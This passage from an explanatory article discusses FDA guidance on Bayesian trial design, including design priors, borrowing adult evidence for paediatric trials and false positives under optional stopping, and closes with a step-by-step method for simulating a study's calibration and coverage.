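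When the company and the FDA agree not to hold a trial to the 2.5 per cent limit, the FDA asks how the trial would perform over a range of effects. The guidance distinguishes the analysis prior from generating priors, which it calls "design priors". The company uses design priors to calculate the chance of success, the share of successes in which the drug works, and the accuracy of its estimates and intervals. The FDA wants it to try several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones. The FDA also warns, as Rosenbaum and Rubin found in 1984, that results depend more on the analysis prior when the sample is small, or when an early interim look makes it "effectively small".

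For trials that borrow outside evidence, the FDA also asks for simulations in which the new data contradict the prior, including cases where the drug does nothing. These show how often a useless drug would succeed, although the FDA sets no limit on that rate in advance. The danger is clearest in trials on children. The FDA warns in its guidance that a company that gave the adult results full weight could meet the usual success criterion before any child enrolled. No stopping rule would then matter much. One remedy is a prior that mixes the adult evidence with a vague component, so that the adult results count for less if the children's results disagree.

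The guidance leaves to negotiation how wrong the analysis prior may be before poor performance counts against a design, and how wide a range of design priors is enough. In *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, a response to the FDA's support for Bayesian methods, Oke (2026) calls for stronger safeguards. Oke argues that priors should rest on published research, not on the opinions of a few experts, and that analysts should translate each prior into an equivalent amount of data, so that readers can examine the imaginary data as critically as the real data. Oke also recommends reporting a reference analysis without an informative prior alongside the main one. That is sensible for a fixed sample, but in a trial that may stop early, the reference analysis also needs an adjustment for repeated looks at the data. Without one, a flat-prior posterior produced false positives in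 30 per cent of Schultzberg and Frånberg's tests with no true effect.

### Simulating one's own design

Anyone planning a study with optional stopping can run the checks in this literature on an ordinary computer.

1. Write down the analysis prior and the stopping rule, including the times of the looks, the threshold at each and the maximum sample size.
2. Choose several generating priors. One should equal the analysis prior, one should be about half as wide and one about twice as wide. If the effect could be exactly zero, add one with a lump of probability there.
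3. Choose some fixed true values, including zero, the smallest effect that would matter and the effect the study hopes to find.
4. For each generating prior, draw a new true value for every simulated study. For each fixed value, use that value throughout. Generate the data in order, apply the rule as planned, and record the true value, the sample size at stopping, the stated probability and the interval.
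5. For each generating prior, group the studies by stated probability and compare it with the share in which the claim is true, which measures calibration. Report coverage for every generating prior and fixed value, and the false positive rate at zero.

To measure calibration at a fixed effect, the designer has to mix in studies of no effect, as de Heide and Grünwald did.

Ten thousand simulated studies per setting are usually enough. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, the simulated rate will then nearly always fall between 4.5 and 5.5 per cent. When the two priors match, calibration and average coverage should be correct under any noninformative stopping rule. If they are not, there is a mistake in the code.

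Designers should break results down by when the study stopped, because the overall average can look good even if a few early stops give very bad results. If early stops are the problem, the simplest fix is to delay the first look. If false positives are too common when the true effect is zero, the designer can raise the threshold, use a more sceptical prior or stop on a Bayes factor. The designer should then rerun the whole set of simulations, since each of these changes also affects coverage and the size of the estimates.
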